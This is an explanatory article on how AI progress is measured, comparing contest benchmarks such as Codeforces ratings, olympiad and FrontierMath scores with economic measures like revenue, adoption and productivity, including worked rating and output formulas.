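# Contest Benchmarks and Economic Metrics as Measures of AI Progress

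## What the measures try to capture

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) judge its progress by two broad kinds of measures. Developers and outside researchers run AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many of the best known are contest benchmarks, which use problems taken from or modeled on programming and mathematics competitions. Economists and investors look at what customers pay for AI, how many people and firms use it, and how much more an economy produces. Within a few years, AI systems went from weak to elite scores on the contest problems, while the economic figures changed at different rates.

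The mismatch also puzzles people in the field. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with OpenAI's former chief scientist, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that models "seem smarter than their economic impact would imply". Sutskever agreed and called it very confusing. He suspected that developers pick training tasks that resemble the tests and that the resulting skill carries over poorly. Others blame how slowly firms adopt any new technology. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research institute Epoch AI, disputes that the impact is small. In the institute's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, he argued that the huge sums going into AI and the fast growth of its revenue are already a large effect on the world.

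### From a test score to national output

Several steps have to happen before a high benchmark score leads to economic growth, and progress can stall at any of them. The table lists these steps in order, with the measures used for each.

| Link in the chain | What has to happen | Measures at this link |
|---|---|---|
| Ability on a test | A system solves set problems under a scoring rule | Contest ratings, mathematics scores, indices that combine benchmarks |
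| Ability on real work | It finishes work that somebody would otherwise pay a person to do | Task-completion measures |
| Usable product | A developer turns the system into something people can rely on at a bearable price | No standard number; trials and case studies |
| Adoption | People and firms use the product, and keep using it | Surveys and usage records |
| Revenue | They pay for it | Sales, often quoted as a run rate |
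| Output | Users produce more, or the same with less | Productivity statistics, gross domestic product (GDP) |

A task-completion measure tests whether an AI system can finish a realistic piece of work, and scores the result against human time, pay or quality. A run rate is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. The links do not always follow the order a table suggests. A firm can pay for subscriptions that its staff never use, and people who use a free chatbot increase adoption without adding revenue.

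Most benchmarks sit at the top of the table. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. The sample ends in 2024, and benchmark developers have since tried to make the tasks more realistic. Even so, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (Burnham, 2026) said that most benchmarking to date had covered fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs, solving mathematics problems and writing reports.

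How much the lower links matter becomes clearer with some arithmetic. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, model the economy as a large collection of tasks. AI's effect on output then depends on how many tasks it affects, how widely firms use it for them, and how much it gains them each time. In the model the price of overall output is

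P = (Σ ωᵢ · cᵢ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

where ωᵢ is the share of spending that went to task i at the start, cᵢ is the task's cost now relative to its cost then, and σ says how easily one task can stand in for another. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5. Tasks are then complements: cheap contract review is worth less if everything around it costs as much as before.

Suppose that AI makes a tenth of all tasks, measured by spending, free, while wages and the cost of capital stay the same. With σ at 0.5, the price of output falls from 1 to 0.9², or 0.81, and the same incomes buy about 23 percent more. Now suppose that firms use the AI in only one out of five cases where they could. The price falls to 0.98², or about 0.96, and the gain shrinks to roughly 4 percent. The AI would get the same test score in both cases because its ability is the same.

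The gain cannot exceed 23 percent, however good the system becomes at that tenth of tasks, because those tasks are already free. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, draw a similar lesson from the economist Ben Jones's work on research and development. They conclude that covering many tasks matters more than superhuman skill at a few, since physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption hold back the rest. The 23 percent ceiling depends on σ, and there is no ceiling if σ is one or higher. Published estimates of σ run from below one to above it.

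A model might win a programming contest but be unable to maintain a company's billing software. In the contest, it receives a full statement of each problem and writes perhaps a hundred lines of code, and hidden tests show within seconds whether the code works. The billing software spans many files and implements rules that nobody wrote down, such as a discount that three old customers still get. A change that corrects one invoice can break another, and the error may go unnoticed until the end of the month. Sutskever described a smaller example to Patel, in which a model fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. If the company kept its engineers and dropped the AI, the contest rating would accurately show an improvement, and the company's productivity figures would accurately show none.

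### Economically transformative AI

Much of the interest in these numbers comes from the question of how close the world is to economically transformative AI, meaning AI able to do so much paid work that it changes the growth or structure of the whole economy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He admitted that this left a great deal to judgment, and added more detailed tests. One is whether AI could perform, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or accounted for more than half of the world's wages. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) still found it far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would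 amount to.

According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal set the threshold for transformative AI at growth in total factor productivity of at least three to five times the historical average. (Total factor productivity is the part of output not explained by the quantities of labour and capital.) *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a much stricter definition, which requires machines to do every economically valuable task better than humans, without help.

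These definitions differ in what they measure as well as in how demanding they are, which is why progress toward transformative AI cannot be measured directly. Karnofsky's wage test concerns what AI could do, whether or not firms let it. Applying the test would require a trustworthy examination covering half of the world's paid work, and none exists. A productivity threshold concerns what AI has already done. Statisticians could confirm that an economy had crossed it only afterwards, and the figures from a few years earlier might have looked ordinary. Korinek and colleagues make this point about the labour market, where the effects of AI have so far been fairly muted. That record is equally consistent with a future in which AI changes little and with the opening years of an extreme one, because in their scenarios almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

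Simply counting the tasks that AI has taken over doesn't work either, because the list of human tasks changes as machines take them on. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) make this point in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an early draft of their research agenda, where they estimate that machines have probably already automated more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800. They expect no sharp boundary in any single indicator and recommend watching many together. They also leave economists to establish how far, if at all, benchmark scores correspond to economic usefulness.

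### Proxies and how they fail

A proxy is a quantity that people can observe and use in place of one they cannot. Every measure in the table is a proxy for progress toward transformative AI, and a benchmark is usually also a proxy for something more immediate, such as skill at mathematics. Psychologists, who have long tested for things like personality, use the term construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the tester wants to measure. AI researchers often do not check for it. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they mostly report benchmark results as if these were the same as capabilities.

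A proxy measure can change without a matching change in what it is meant to track. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that students sit without calculators. The contest uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger ones. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks, discussed GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions that a web search does not answer, on the Epoch AI podcast. He would have predicted far bigger effects on the economy and society if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve such questions than had appeared by the time models scored around 50 percent. He had a similar complaint about GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, because systems did very well on it without a matching change in productivity statistics.

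Burnham answered that people had asked too much of these tests. GDPval gives the system a defined task and the documents it needs, so a good score is evidence that AI can do self-contained jobs of that sort, but not that it can replace the person who has to work out what the job is. This seems right, but it leaves most of the difficulty in place, because hardly anyone cares about self-contained tasks for their own sake. Adamczewski replied that it is hard to say how similar a real task must be to those in the test before the score applies to it.

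A proxy can also stay still when its target moves, as economic statistics have done before. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Axios' *What AI means for growth, incomes and inflation* (2023) recounts that information technology did not start to drive a surge in productivity until the mid-1990s. Economists have since proposed a mechanism, the productivity J-curve, which *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises. A technology with many uses can require large investments in new procedures, skills and organisation before it raises productivity. Statisticians count the cost of retraining staff but do not record the resulting skills as an asset, so measured productivity can stagnate, or even dip, while firms build the capacity for later gains.

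Official statistics leave out some output. In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss value from companies, chiefly Nvidia, that design chips and outsource the manufacturing.

When benchmark scores rise but measured productivity stays flat, there are at least two possible explanations, and the two trends alone can't establish which is right. The scores may have risen without any gain in useful ability, or useful ability may have grown without changing the productivity statistics.

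### How training and testing shape a score

One reason contest scores can run ahead of other measures is the way developers train reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing, then add reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In the procedure Sutskever described to Patel, the model receives a problem and may take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score is used as the training signal for every step, making the model more likely to repeat what led to success. The reward is verifiable when a computer can calculate it automatically, by testing the code or comparing the final answer with the known one. Contest problems provide many such rewards, but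 no program can decide whether a billing system will be easy to change in two years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) generalizes the point, arguing that people can automate whatever they can measure, however complex it is. Epoch AI considers it an open question how well the training carries over to tasks that are harder to verify.

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer it appears to work out, which raises its score without any gain in ability. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers collect training text from the web, where people post test questions. Old material carries the greatest risk, and Bean and colleagues found that 38.2 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Epoch AI puts its records of test runs behind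 a barrier against bots to keep the questions out of training data. Such a barrier can't prevent a subtler problem, in which a developer trains on new tasks that closely resemble a hidden test without ever having seen the test.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Models may keep improving, but the benchmark can no longer measure it. According to the host of the Epoch AI discussion, most benchmarks now saturate within months, and very good ones last a year or two. GPQA, which dates from late 2023, lasted about two years by Burnham's estimate. While Adamczewski was building MirrorCode, in which an AI system must rewrite an existing program without seeing its source code, models mastered many of the early tasks before he could release the benchmark. Burnham did not consider this a waste, because a test that systems already pass at release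 still establishes that they can do those tasks.

Finally, a score belongs to a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. In the MirrorCode runs, for example, the systems used compaction, which condenses earlier work so that a run can extend to many times the length of text the model can hold at once. Changing the harness can change the score even when the model stays the same, but comparisons often ignore this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cautions that the scores Epoch AI gathers from outside sources generally do not come from the same harness for every model. This is a source of error when ranking models, but it hardly matters to a company buying an AI product, because the company gets the model and harness together and an improvement in either can make the product more useful.

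## Competitive programming ratings and how they are computed

Most well-known programming ratings of AI systems refer to Codeforces, a website that holds live programming contests. A typical round has five to seven problems and lasts two or three hours, according to *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark paper from ByteDance. Each problem sets an exact task, with limits on running time and memory. Contestants submit programs, which must pass all of the site's hidden tests to count. Harder problems carry more points, quick solutions earn more than slow ones, and failed attempts incur a penalty. Contestants can also submit inputs that make other people's apparently correct programs fail, and the site adds those inputs to its tests.

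Codeforces turns the final standings into ratings with a system close to the Elo system in chess. If A has the rating Ra and B has the rating Rb, the chance that A finishes ahead of B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

The predicted chance that one contestant finishes ahead of another depends only on the gap between their ratings. If the ratings are equal, the chance is one half, and every 400 points of difference multiplies the higher-rated contestant's odds by ten. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got a rating of 2724, and an earlier OpenAI system, o1-ioi, got 2214. The gap is 510 points, so o3's chance of finishing ahead is 1/(1 + 10^(−510/400)), or about 95 percent.

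The site rates problems on the same scale as contestants. A contestant rated 3000 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 3000. A contestant rated 2724, 276 points lower, has a 1/(1 + 10^(276/400)) chance of solving it, or about 17 percent.

A contest produces a ranking, so a rating system needs some way to get from a rank to a number. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CODEELO*, a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, use one equation:

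m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

Here m is the model's rank, rᵢ is the rating of human participant i, and r is the rating to find. Each term is the chance that one participant finishes ahead of a contestant rated r, so the sum is the expected number of participants who finish ahead. This sum falls as r rises, so a computer can search numerically for the one value that fits. Suppose four humans rated 2000, 2200, 2400 and 2600 enter a contest, and two of them finish ahead of the model. At r = 2300, the chances for the 2000 and 2600 players add up to one, as do the chances for the 2200 and 2400 players. The total is two, so the model's rating for that contest is 2300.

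A contestant with two people ahead is third, so the sum should equal the rank minus one, but Quan and colleagues' published equation uses the rank itself. The difference hardly matters in a field of thousands, except for a system that comes first.

### How a machine gets a rating

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes, mostly in an appendix, how OpenAI arrived at o3's rating of 2724. Researchers replayed 12 top-division contests rather than entering the model in live ones. The contests were held between December 2023 and August 2024, after the end of o3's training data. As a further check for contamination, the researchers searched the training data for text close in meaning to the test problems. They left out one contest because it included an interactive problem, where a program exchanges messages with the judge, and grading it was inconvenient.

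For each problem, o3 produced 1,162 attempts, and a learned scoring function chose up to ten to submit. The problem counted as solved if any submission passed the full set of tests. Human contestants are at a slight disadvantage because they see only the results of a preliminary set of tests during a round. The researchers thought this made little difference, since the preliminary tests in these rounds are usually strong and o3 rarely needed many tries.

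Choosing well among the attempts mattered more. On one problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 attempts were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct attempt about 5 percent of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct one first.

Speed was hard to score fairly because a model can work on every problem at once. For each problem o3 solved, the researchers gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. They expected that using o3's real thinking time, on a large enough cluster of chips, would have produced a higher rating. They then worked out o3's rank in each contest and took the rating that made those ranks most likely, given the ratings of the human contestants. The method also recovered the known ratings of human contestants from their results.

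CodeElo is stricter about judging. Its bot submits each program to Codeforces, which runs it against the hidden tests on the site's own machines. This also allows correct judging of the roughly 30 percent of problems that accept several different answers, which need a special checking program that the site keeps private. Models get eight attempts per problem. Quan and colleagues assume that a model answers within the first minute, so it loses no points for time, but failed attempts still lower its score. They used 387 problems from 54 contests held between May and November 2024, and left out the top division because most models could not solve even its easiest problems. A typical model's rating had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points across contests, too much for a single contest to be informative, but averaging over all 54 reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points.

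In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compute ratings without using ranks. They treat each problem as an opponent with a known rating and find the model rating that best fits the model's record of passes and failures. A prior assumption about likely ratings keeps the estimate finite even for a model that passes or fails everything. Their method does not account for speed. They estimate that other reports inflate a model's rating by 200 to 300 points by assuming it types infinitely fast.

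| | OpenAI's paper | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 12 top-division contests | 387 problems from 54 contests, without the top division | 584 problems collected up to April 2025 |
| Submissions per problem | 10 (for o3, chosen from 1,162 attempts) | 8 | 1 in the main results |
| Can the model run its code? | Yes, for o1 and o3 | No | No |
| Treatment of speed | Median score of human solvers | Answer within the first minute | Ignored |
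| Basis of the rating | Rank among people | Rank among people | Ratings of problems passed and failed |
| Result for GPT-4o | 808 | 668 | 592 |

The last row may compare different versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, but a gap of more than 200 points under one model name is still a reason not to compare ratings from different sources. Percentiles also vary by source. OpenAI placed a rating of 808 at the 11th percentile of human competitors, while the same rating falls at about the 31st in the table of human ratings that Quan and colleagues compiled.

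### From 808 to 3455

The competitive programming ratings of OpenAI's models rose from 808 for GPT-4o to 1258 for o1-preview, 1673 for o1, 2214 for o1-ioi and 2724 for o3. The company announced o1-preview in September 2024 and o3 that December. By OpenAI's own count, o3 would have ranked among the 200 best active contestants in the world.

Better models account for only part of the rise. OpenAI built o1-ioi by training o1 further on programming problems, which raised the rating from 1673 to 1807. Discarding programs that failed the public example tests raised it to 2092, and a longer hand-written procedure for choosing submissions raised it to 2214. Of the 541 points gained, 134 came from the extra training and 407 from selection. OpenAI dropped the hand-written procedure for o3, which had learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow but simple solution and comparing its output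 with that of the fast one. OpenAI's paper also reported gains on software engineering tests.

In February 2026, Google announced a rating of 3455 for an upgraded version of Deep Think, its extended reasoning mode, in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The Elo formula implies that a contestant with that rating would beat o3 more than 98 percent of the time and solve a problem rated 3000 about 93 percent of the time. The rating is self-reported, and dhuamanilu (2026), a Codeforces user, noted that the benchmark specified "No tools" and asked whether anyone with early access had tried the model on recent top-division rounds. Without a shared protocol, the 731-point gap between o3 and Deep Think is only a rough measure of progress.

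Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro seem to have risen too, though the evidence is weaker. LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a rating of 2887, the highest of the three models listed. The page says the benchmark includes problems from LeetCode, which Zheng and colleagues deliberately excluded, so there is reason for some caution about the rating. If the rating is right, the model should solve about a third of problems rated 3000.

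The older and easier LiveCodeBench is saturated. In September 2026, the top seven models on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) scored between 88.2 and 90.5 percent, and Vals AI has archived the benchmark.

### How the rules change the result

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the world programming championship for school students. Contestants work alone on three problems a day for two days, with five hours each day. They can score up to 600 points, with partial credit for subtasks.

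In 2024, o1-ioi competed in the International Olympiad in Informatics under the same rules as human contestants, including a limit of 50 submissions per problem. It generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. The system tested them on inputs the model had generated, grouped programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted programs from the best ones. It scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Choosing the submissions at random would have scored 156 points on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection procedure, the model scored 362 points, just above the gold medal threshold.

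The model had evidently written many correct programs that it failed to identify as correct. With 10,000 submissions, the contest's judge identified them instead. This seriously limits what the higher score shows about useful work, because a company that needs a program seldom has a judge that already has the right answers. A checkpoint of o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions rather than 10,000. OpenAI ran that test after the contest, but the model's training data ended before the contest.

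Nvidia had a similar experience with its Nemotron models. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ginsburg (2026) reported that training on contest problems raised a small model's score on the 2025 IOI problems from 130 to 291 points. A procedure for generating, testing and revising solutions then added slightly more than the training had, bringing the score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

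Tools can matter as much as extra submissions. OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini, a small reasoning model released in April 2025, with a terminal to run code and several attempts at each problem. Zheng and colleagues tested its strongest setting, o4-mini-high, with no terminal and one attempt, and obtained 2116. When they allowed the medium setting ten attempts instead of one, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334. They attributed most of the remaining gap to 2719, roughly 400 points, to the tools. This is a plausible conjecture, though the settings and problems also differed. With a terminal, a model can catch errors by compiling its program and running the examples. Without one, o4-mini-high made unusually many compilation errors, perhaps because it had learned to rely on the compiler during training.

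The 2116 rating is better for judging the model's reasoning alone, because Zheng and colleagues removed the tools to isolate it. A buyer gets the model together with its harness, so 2719 is more useful for deciding what to buy.

### What LiveCodeBench Pro found

Zheng and colleagues collected their 584 problems from Codeforces, the IOI, university contests and related competitions. They saved each problem as it appeared, before anyone could post a solution. Olympiad medalists labelled the problems by the kind of thinking they require, then examined 125 failed submissions from o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, and 125 from people with similar ratings.

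No model solved any problem rated above 3000. The best, o4-mini-high, solved 83 percent of the problems rated up to 2000 and 53 percent of those between 2000 and 3000. The score of zero above 3000 adds little information beyond the rating, although it attracted attention. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 2116 has about a 0.6 percent chance of solving a problem rated 3000, so most people with that rating would also have scored zero.

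Models did well on problems where a known technique applies, such as the segment tree, a standard structure for answering questions about ranges of data, but worse on problems where the solver has to notice something new. In one problem of the second kind, two players take turns repainting a row of red and blue cells, and the program must determine who wins for up to half a million cells. Calculating the answer directly is too slow, but computing small cases reveals a pattern that repeats every 34 values, and a program that uses it fits in about twenty lines. On game theory and other problems that depend on such insights, most models' ratings fell below 1500.

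Raw pass rates would have hidden some of this. The model o4-mini-high solved 75 percent of the problems that called for two pointers, a simple technique, and 37 percent of the segment tree problems. But the segment tree problems were much harder, so its rating on them was higher, at 2495 compared with 1923 on the two-pointer problems.

The submissions from o3-mini contained 34 more errors in algorithm logic than the human submissions, but 25 fewer implementation errors. Reasoning training seemed to help least where the models were weakest. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 rated nearly 1,400 points above its non-reasoning counterpart V3 in combinatorics, but its gain in game theory was among the smallest. Zheng and colleagues wondered whether reasoning at length was inherently limited on such problems, or whether the gains would come once models passed some threshold. Results from 2026 make an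 inherent limit look much less likely.

*AetherCode* raised the related objection that short Codeforces rounds leave little room for problems that require long, complicated programs, so ratings from them might overstate a model's ability. On 456 problems from olympiads and university contests, o4-mini-high solved 35.5 percent at the first attempt, and 3.8 percent of those that no human contestant had solved. These results were fair for the models tested, but systems with more computing power were already doing far better at the contests themselves.

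### Live contests, 2025 and 2026

Live contests remove some doubts about simulated ones, because the problems are new to everyone and the developer cannot choose afterwards which contests to replay. At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system scored at gold medal level and ranked behind only five of the 330 human participants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A year earlier, o1-ioi had finished in the middle of the field.

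In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer and have five hours to solve 10 to 13 problems. At the 2025 World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, which would have put it first, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold medal level. OpenAI used a group of general reasoning models, and one of them, GPT-5, solved 11 of the problems. OpenAI says it did not train its systems specifically for each competition.

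A single win can still give a misleading impression of an agent's skill. In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 people in a four-hour contest on AtCoder, a Japanese site, using about $1,300 of calls to other companies' models. The contest was heuristic, meaning programs competed to find the best approximate answer to a problem too hard to solve exactly. But CNews reported in *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) that the agent's rating corresponded to only 66th place among active users, because it had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests.

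OpenAI's result at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026 is much harder to attribute to luck. In 2025, its model finished second in the heuristic division, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho). According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models were not then good enough to enter the algorithm division, which requires exact solutions. In 2026, OpenAI won both divisions. Its system solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. In the heuristic division, Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

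AtCoder's algorithm finals favour problems that take a lot of thought and relatively little code, which is close to the weakness Zheng and colleagues had found a year earlier. OpenAI's system struggled with two of the five problems, solving one after about three hours and the other later. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier its systems could not have solved most of the set. OpenAI sponsored the event, and its system ran in an exhibition match with no internet access. The system was not limited to the computing power of a human finalist's laptop, so the result shows what it can do but not how much it costs to run.

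The following month, Nvidia ran a version of its larger Nemotron model on the IOI problems during the contest in Tashkent. Ginsburg reports that it scored 535.4 out of 600 under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The gold threshold was 361.12 and the best human score was 498.27, a figure also given in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китай спечели 3 златни и 1 сребърен медал на олимпиадата по информатика* (2026). The AI score comes from Nvidia's own paper, which describes it as the first by an AI system to exceed the top human score on an IOI problem set.

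### A projection of 400 points every three months

In early 2025 the writer Magnus Vinding noticed that the ratings of OpenAI's models had risen by about 400 points at each step from GPT-4o to o1-preview, o1-mini and o3-mini. People at OpenAI had reported that training runs took around three months. *Naive projection about o4 and beyond* extends the trend for models about as cheap to run as o1-mini, projecting ratings of 2400 in March 2025, 2800 in June, 3600 in December, 4000 in March 2026 and 4400 in June 2026. Heavy use of computing power might add another 700 points. Vinding meant the projection as a baseline for judging whether progress slowed down or sped up.

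In April 2025, OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini, slightly above the projection, though that result included tools and several attempts. By February 2026 the projection had reached about 3900, while Google reported 3455 for Deep Think. Because Deep Think reasons at length, it is arguably fairer to compare it with the high-compute version of the projection, which was about 4600, more than 1100 points above Deep Think's rating. The best rating in these reports rose by 731 points in the 14 months from o3's announcement in December 2024 to the Deep Think upgrade, or about 160 points every three months.

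So ratings rose less than half as fast as Vinding projected. Yet within 18 months of the projection, an AI system had beaten a field of the world's best programmers, which is roughly what a rating of 4400 would have meant in practice. A rating of 3900 might also have been enough. The July 2026 contest cannot show which number was closer, because ratings that high are very hard to estimate.

### Near and above the best humans

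An Elo rating is based on comparisons with opponents, and few opponents have ratings near the top. In November 2024, the 99th percentile of human ratings on Codeforces was 2157 and the highest was 4009. The rating of a system that outperforms nearly everyone therefore depends on a handful of people and the few problems they find difficult.

The calculation does not work for a system that always wins. If the system comes first against 12 people, all rated 3500, the equation in CodeElo, with m set to 1, gives it a rating of about 3,920. Coming first against 24 such people gives it about 4,040, only because the field is larger. In the stricter version of the equation, the sum must equal the number of people ahead of the system. No finite rating satisfies this, because that number is zero and every term in the sum is positive. Neither version takes the margin of victory into account.

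Using problems as opponents does not get around this. Codeforces derives problem ratings from human results, so a problem that nobody solved has no precise rating. In the 12 contests that OpenAI replayed, the highest problem rating was 3500, shared by ten problems. By the formula, a contestant rated 4000 would fail about one problem in every two runs through those ten, while a contestant rated 4400 would fail about one in every 18 runs. Telling the two apart would take far more than 12 such contests.

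Rating a model with a single number also assumes that problems harder for people are harder for machines. This did not always hold for o3. Of its 1,162 attempts at one problem rated 3400, 143 were correct. On a problem rated 2000, which the formula would give it a 98 percent chance of solving, only one attempt was correct, and the scoring function did not select it. Two systems with equal ratings may therefore fail on different problems, so a buyer could not tell from the rating which failures to expect.

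The contests used to rate models may also be changing. Zheng and colleagues found that models' ratings fell sharply on the newest contests in their data, with o4-mini-high dropping from above 2300 to around 1900. They suggested that organisers had begun choosing problems that exploit models' weaknesses, to limit cheating by contestants who use AI. Ordinary changes in contest style could also explain the drop. If organisers did adapt, a rating of 2700 on old problems means something different from a rating of 2700 on new ones.

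Points and solving times remain somewhat informative after ratings no longer are. Minaiev said that in tests on earlier contests, OpenAI's system had usually solved everything in under an hour, so the hours it needed in July show that harder problems can still slow it down. IOI scores leave less room to measure progress, since a later system can gain fewer than 65 points over Nvidia's 535.4.

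## Mathematics scores from contest answers to unsolved problems

As AI models have neared top scores on mathematics tests, developers have set harder questions. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts that about five years ago, OpenAI's researchers celebrated when a model scored 55 percent on a test of grade-school word problems. Children aged nine to twelve had scored 60 percent on it. In October 2026, the company published hundreds of manuscripts on problems it described as unsolved. Most of the scores people quote from the years between come from four kinds of test.

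| Test | What the system hands in | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 15 whole numbers | One point for each match with the official answer |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Six written proofs | Human markers give each proof up to 7 points |
| FrontierMath | One definite answer per problem, such as a number or a formula | A program checks the answer |
| Sets of open problems | A proof or construction that nobody has found before | Proof-checking software, a purpose-built program or expert referees |

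Harder mathematics is also harder to mark. Anyone can check whether two whole numbers match, but a specialist may need weeks to decide whether a new proof is right, which limits how many hard problems a test can include.

### AIME and the luck of 15 questions

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works and a computer can mark a paper instantly. The organisers set two papers a year, and all but the newest may have appeared in a model's training data.

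A single paper is also very short. Suppose a model can solve a share p of all problems of this kind, and a paper contains n of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the model's score and p, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 0.8 and n at 15, the standard error is √(0.16/15), or about 10 percentage points. About nine times in ten, the model would get 10 to 14 answers right, for a score of 67 to 93 percent. Two equally able models could easily finish two problems apart, and that 13-point gap would look like real progress on a chart.

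Testers often average a model's scores over many runs of the same paper, which removes the luck in the model's own attempts but not the luck in which 15 problems the organisers chose. To halve the remaining error, a tester needs 60 problems, or two years of AIME papers. Even a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with a true success rate of 82 percent would get all 15 right about once in 20 papers.

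### Olympiad medals, official and otherwise

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires full proofs. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each for six problems, and the maximum score is 42 points.

In July 2025, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI ran the test itself, without internet access or software tools, and three former IMO winners marked the proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Google DeepMind then announced that its model had also solved five problems and that the olympiad's coordinators had marked its work. Official marks establish whether the proofs are correct, but the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much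 computing power they used and whether people had helped, as Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* reports.

The models that customers could buy that summer did worse than the ones that earned medals. When the website MathArena gave the same problems to five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, none produced a completely correct solution. Thinking time probably explains part of the difference. A member of OpenAI's team told Scientific American that late in the project they had let the model think for hours, with surprising gains.

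Unlike research problems, olympiad problems are also guaranteed to have a solution that a talented teenager can find in an afternoon. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. By 2026, the companies' most prominent claims were about research problems.

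### FrontierMath from 5 to 97.6 percent

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs with OpenAI's support, sits between contests and research. Mathematicians wrote several hundred unpublished problems for it, each with a definite answer that a program can check. Problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and those in Tier 4 are research-level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days.

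The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI put the best Tier 4 score at about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13 percent, that autumn. A second run also solved six, and the two runs together solved eight different problems. The best score reportedly reached 48 percent by May 2026. QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September, about one problem short of a perfect score.

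The last figure comes from a corrected set of problems, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. For Tier 4, Epoch AI's changelog lists 12 problems corrected and seven removed, which left 43 of the original 50.

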